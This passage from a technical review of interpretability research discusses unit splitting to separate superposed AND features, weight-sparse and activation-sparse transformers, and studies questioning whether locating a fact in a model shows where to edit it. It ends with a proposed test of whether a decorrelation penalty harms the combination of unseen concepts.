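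They then replaced each hidden unit with two, gave each new unit half of the original's inputs, and removed the smallest weights so that the number of nonzero weights stayed the same. After further training, accuracy rose to 99.4 per cent when the split kept the four inputs of each AND together, and to 88.7 per cent when the split was random. They also trained the unsplit network further, so extra training doesn't explain the difference.

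A random split helps because it rarely leaves two complete ANDs sharing one unit. If a coin toss decides which half each input joins, all eight inputs of two ANDs end up on the same new unit with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128. The benefit is limited because the split also usually separates the four inputs of a single AND, which stay together with probability only 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. With eight original units, about a third of the ANDs would have no new unit that receives all four of their inputs.

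Even the better split doesn't put each AND on its own unit, since every new unit still receives the inputs of four ANDs. It also requires knowing the formula. For image classifiers, where nobody knows the underlying features, Kong and colleagues grouped inputs by similarities in the trained weights, which worked about as well as splitting them at random. The gains were smaller in wider networks because they had less interference to remove. The method adds activations but keeps the number of weights fixed, so any gain in speed depends on hardware and software that handle sparse weights well. Kong and colleagues have not tried it on transformers.

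### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted connections throughout a language model in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with few input and output connections has less opportunity to help represent many concepts. The restriction limits each unit's inputs, whereas the strongest decorrelation penalty increased them.

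They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every unit outside it was fixed at that unit's average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with similar overall prediction loss.

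The circuit for closing strings needs 12 nodes and 9 connections. One feed-forward unit responds to any opening quotation mark, so it computes something closer to OR than AND. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the type from there. The circuit is small and readable, but attention combines the two signals, so it isn't an example of an AND on one feed-forward unit.

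Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both problems. In the more complex circuits, concepts also remained spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

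Later work supports the claim that these models are easier to read, but it also shows that the circuits found by the search can be misleading. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The essay *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a replication that also found smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less so on a third. But the search could find a circuit even for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing the right pronoun. One node responded to female names inside an extracted circuit but to male names in the full model. These are faults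 in the search, not in sparse training, but they mean that a small circuit may not show where the full model computes something.

Limiting activations instead of weights takes less compute. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 feed-forward units in each layer to be active at a time. Another language model wrote a description of each sampled unit, then used it to predict when the unit would fire. These predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for units in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 50 per cent for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many feed-forward units as the ordinary one to reach that loss. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary feed-forward layer to imitate a sparse one, each of its units mixed about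 150 of the sparse units. They did not test whether the sparse units compute conjunctions.

### Does locating a concept show where to edit it?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to edit a fact in a model is where the fact is located. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject's name, restored the activations of a few layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. They then edited the fact at different layers with ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward weight matrix.

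The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the location of the fact raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Across all the editing methods and tasks, including attempts to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it, location explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variance.

One reason is that ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for the location to predict. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers.

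Editing one unit can also erase a conjunction that is copied across many units. Suppose 100 units all detect a French king and each writes **v**/100, for a total of **v**. Changing one unit's write to −99**v**/100 cancels the other 99 and erases the conjunction, although that unit held only 1 per cent of it. So a successful edit to one unit doesn't show that the concept was stored in that unit, and an edit may not have needed all of Oskin's 562 units. The cancellation is exact only if the copies always fire in the same proportions. If they are only correlated, the large write would cause side effects whenever the edited unit fired without the others.

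Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem when they edited a 7-billion-parameter model to answer more truthfully. Probes selected 16 of its 1,024 attention heads as the likely location of truthfulness. A simple edit worked much better on these heads than on random ones. But when they searched for the best possible edit at each location, random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them matched the effect of fine-tuning attention weights throughout the model.

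The layer to which a fact is traced can also depend on the fact's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced where the Eiffel Tower is to layers 16, 12 and 20 for three different wordings. Broader ranges of layers are more useful than single layers. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied both conventional models and models that fill in hidden words in any order. In both types, tracing and editing pointed to the early and middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced layers, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them.

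A unit's firing pattern may predict the side effects of editing it better than its meaning does. In Oskin's model, units whose activations were usually close to 0 or 1 tended to have fewer side effects when edited (a rank correlation of −0.56), which makes sense because changing a unit's write has no effect where the unit is off. Units whose writes matched a nameable category of words tended to have more side effects. These patterns don't predict whether an edit will fix a problem. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) looked for an easy-to-obtain measurement that would predict whether localised editing would correct an AI agent's failures better than training it to imitate human corrections, but found none.

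### The untested cost of less reuse

Separating concepts may make a network worse at combining them. With 10 titles and 50 countries, a network that has one reusable detector for each title and each country needs 60 detectors, and later layers can combine any title with any country. A network with a separate detector for every combination needs 500, and it has none for combinations missing from its training data.

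Oskin raises this possibility but does not test it. His quality measures use text similar to the training data, on which a model can do well without handling new combinations. He also expects duplicating shared parts to do more harm when a model has fewer parameters to spare. Xu and colleagues' small transformers provide weak evidence in the same direction. The one with more closely aligned attention weights handled unseen combinations better, though weight decay may have helped for other reasons.

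Researchers could test directly whether the decorrelation penalty makes unseen pairings harder for a model to handle. They would remove certain pairings from the training text, such as every passage that mentions both a king and Denmark, but keep plenty of text about each separately. They would then train several models on this text with the penalty and several without it, and compare how well they handle the missing pairings.
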